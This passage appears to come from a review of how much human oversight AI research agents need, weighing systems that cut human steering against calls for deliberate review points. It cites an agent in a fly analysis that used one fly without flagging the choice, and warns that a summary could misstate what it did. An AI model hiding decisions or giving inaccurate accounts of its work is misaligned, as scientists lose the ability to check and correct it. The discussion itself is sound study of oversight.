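Developers of research systems often see human involvement as something to reduce. *pAI/MSc* aims "to reduce by orders of magnitude the human steering required" to turn a chosen hypothesis into a draft paper. *Auto-RecSys* evaluates its system by how much human time each idea takes. On this view, a scientist who has to keep answering an agent's questions delays research that could otherwise continue.

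Passi and Singh regard many of the same decisions as part of the science. Someone has to judge which measurements count, what to exclude and when a result is firm enough to report. A scientist who gives an agent a goal also hands over some of these judgments. Passi and Singh therefore want deliberate "friction", or points where a person can inspect the work and change its direction.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes human guidance that went beyond reviewing the agent's work. After more than 150 attempts, an agent had shown that its model could not fully achieve two goals at once. This freed a person to design an extra step outside the model. The agent would not have reached that step because its task was to improve the model. The paper advises teams to set aside time for human checks between runs and not to expect the agent to question its own score.

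*pAI/MSc* leaves the choice of hypothesis to people, and Passi and Singh don't want anyone to review every action, so the two views differ mainly over the decisions in between. It is hard to know in advance which of those decisions need a person. The agent in the fly task did not present its use of one fly as a decision, so neither fewer questions nor more approval requests would necessarily have brought it to anyone's attention.

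DeBardeleben also considers the objection that human review is not a permanent limit, because checking is largely reasoning and better agents should make it faster. He answers that agents still cannot reason their way to a measurement that nobody has made, or give themselves the authority to act on a result and answer for it. Reading time may therefore shrink much more than decision time. If an auditor agent cut the reading from two hours to ten minutes and the decision still took 20 minutes, one scientist could supervise 17 agents instead of four. But the scientist would have to trust the ten-minute summary, and a summary of the fly analysis could easily have said that the agent had averaged the speeds of all the flies.
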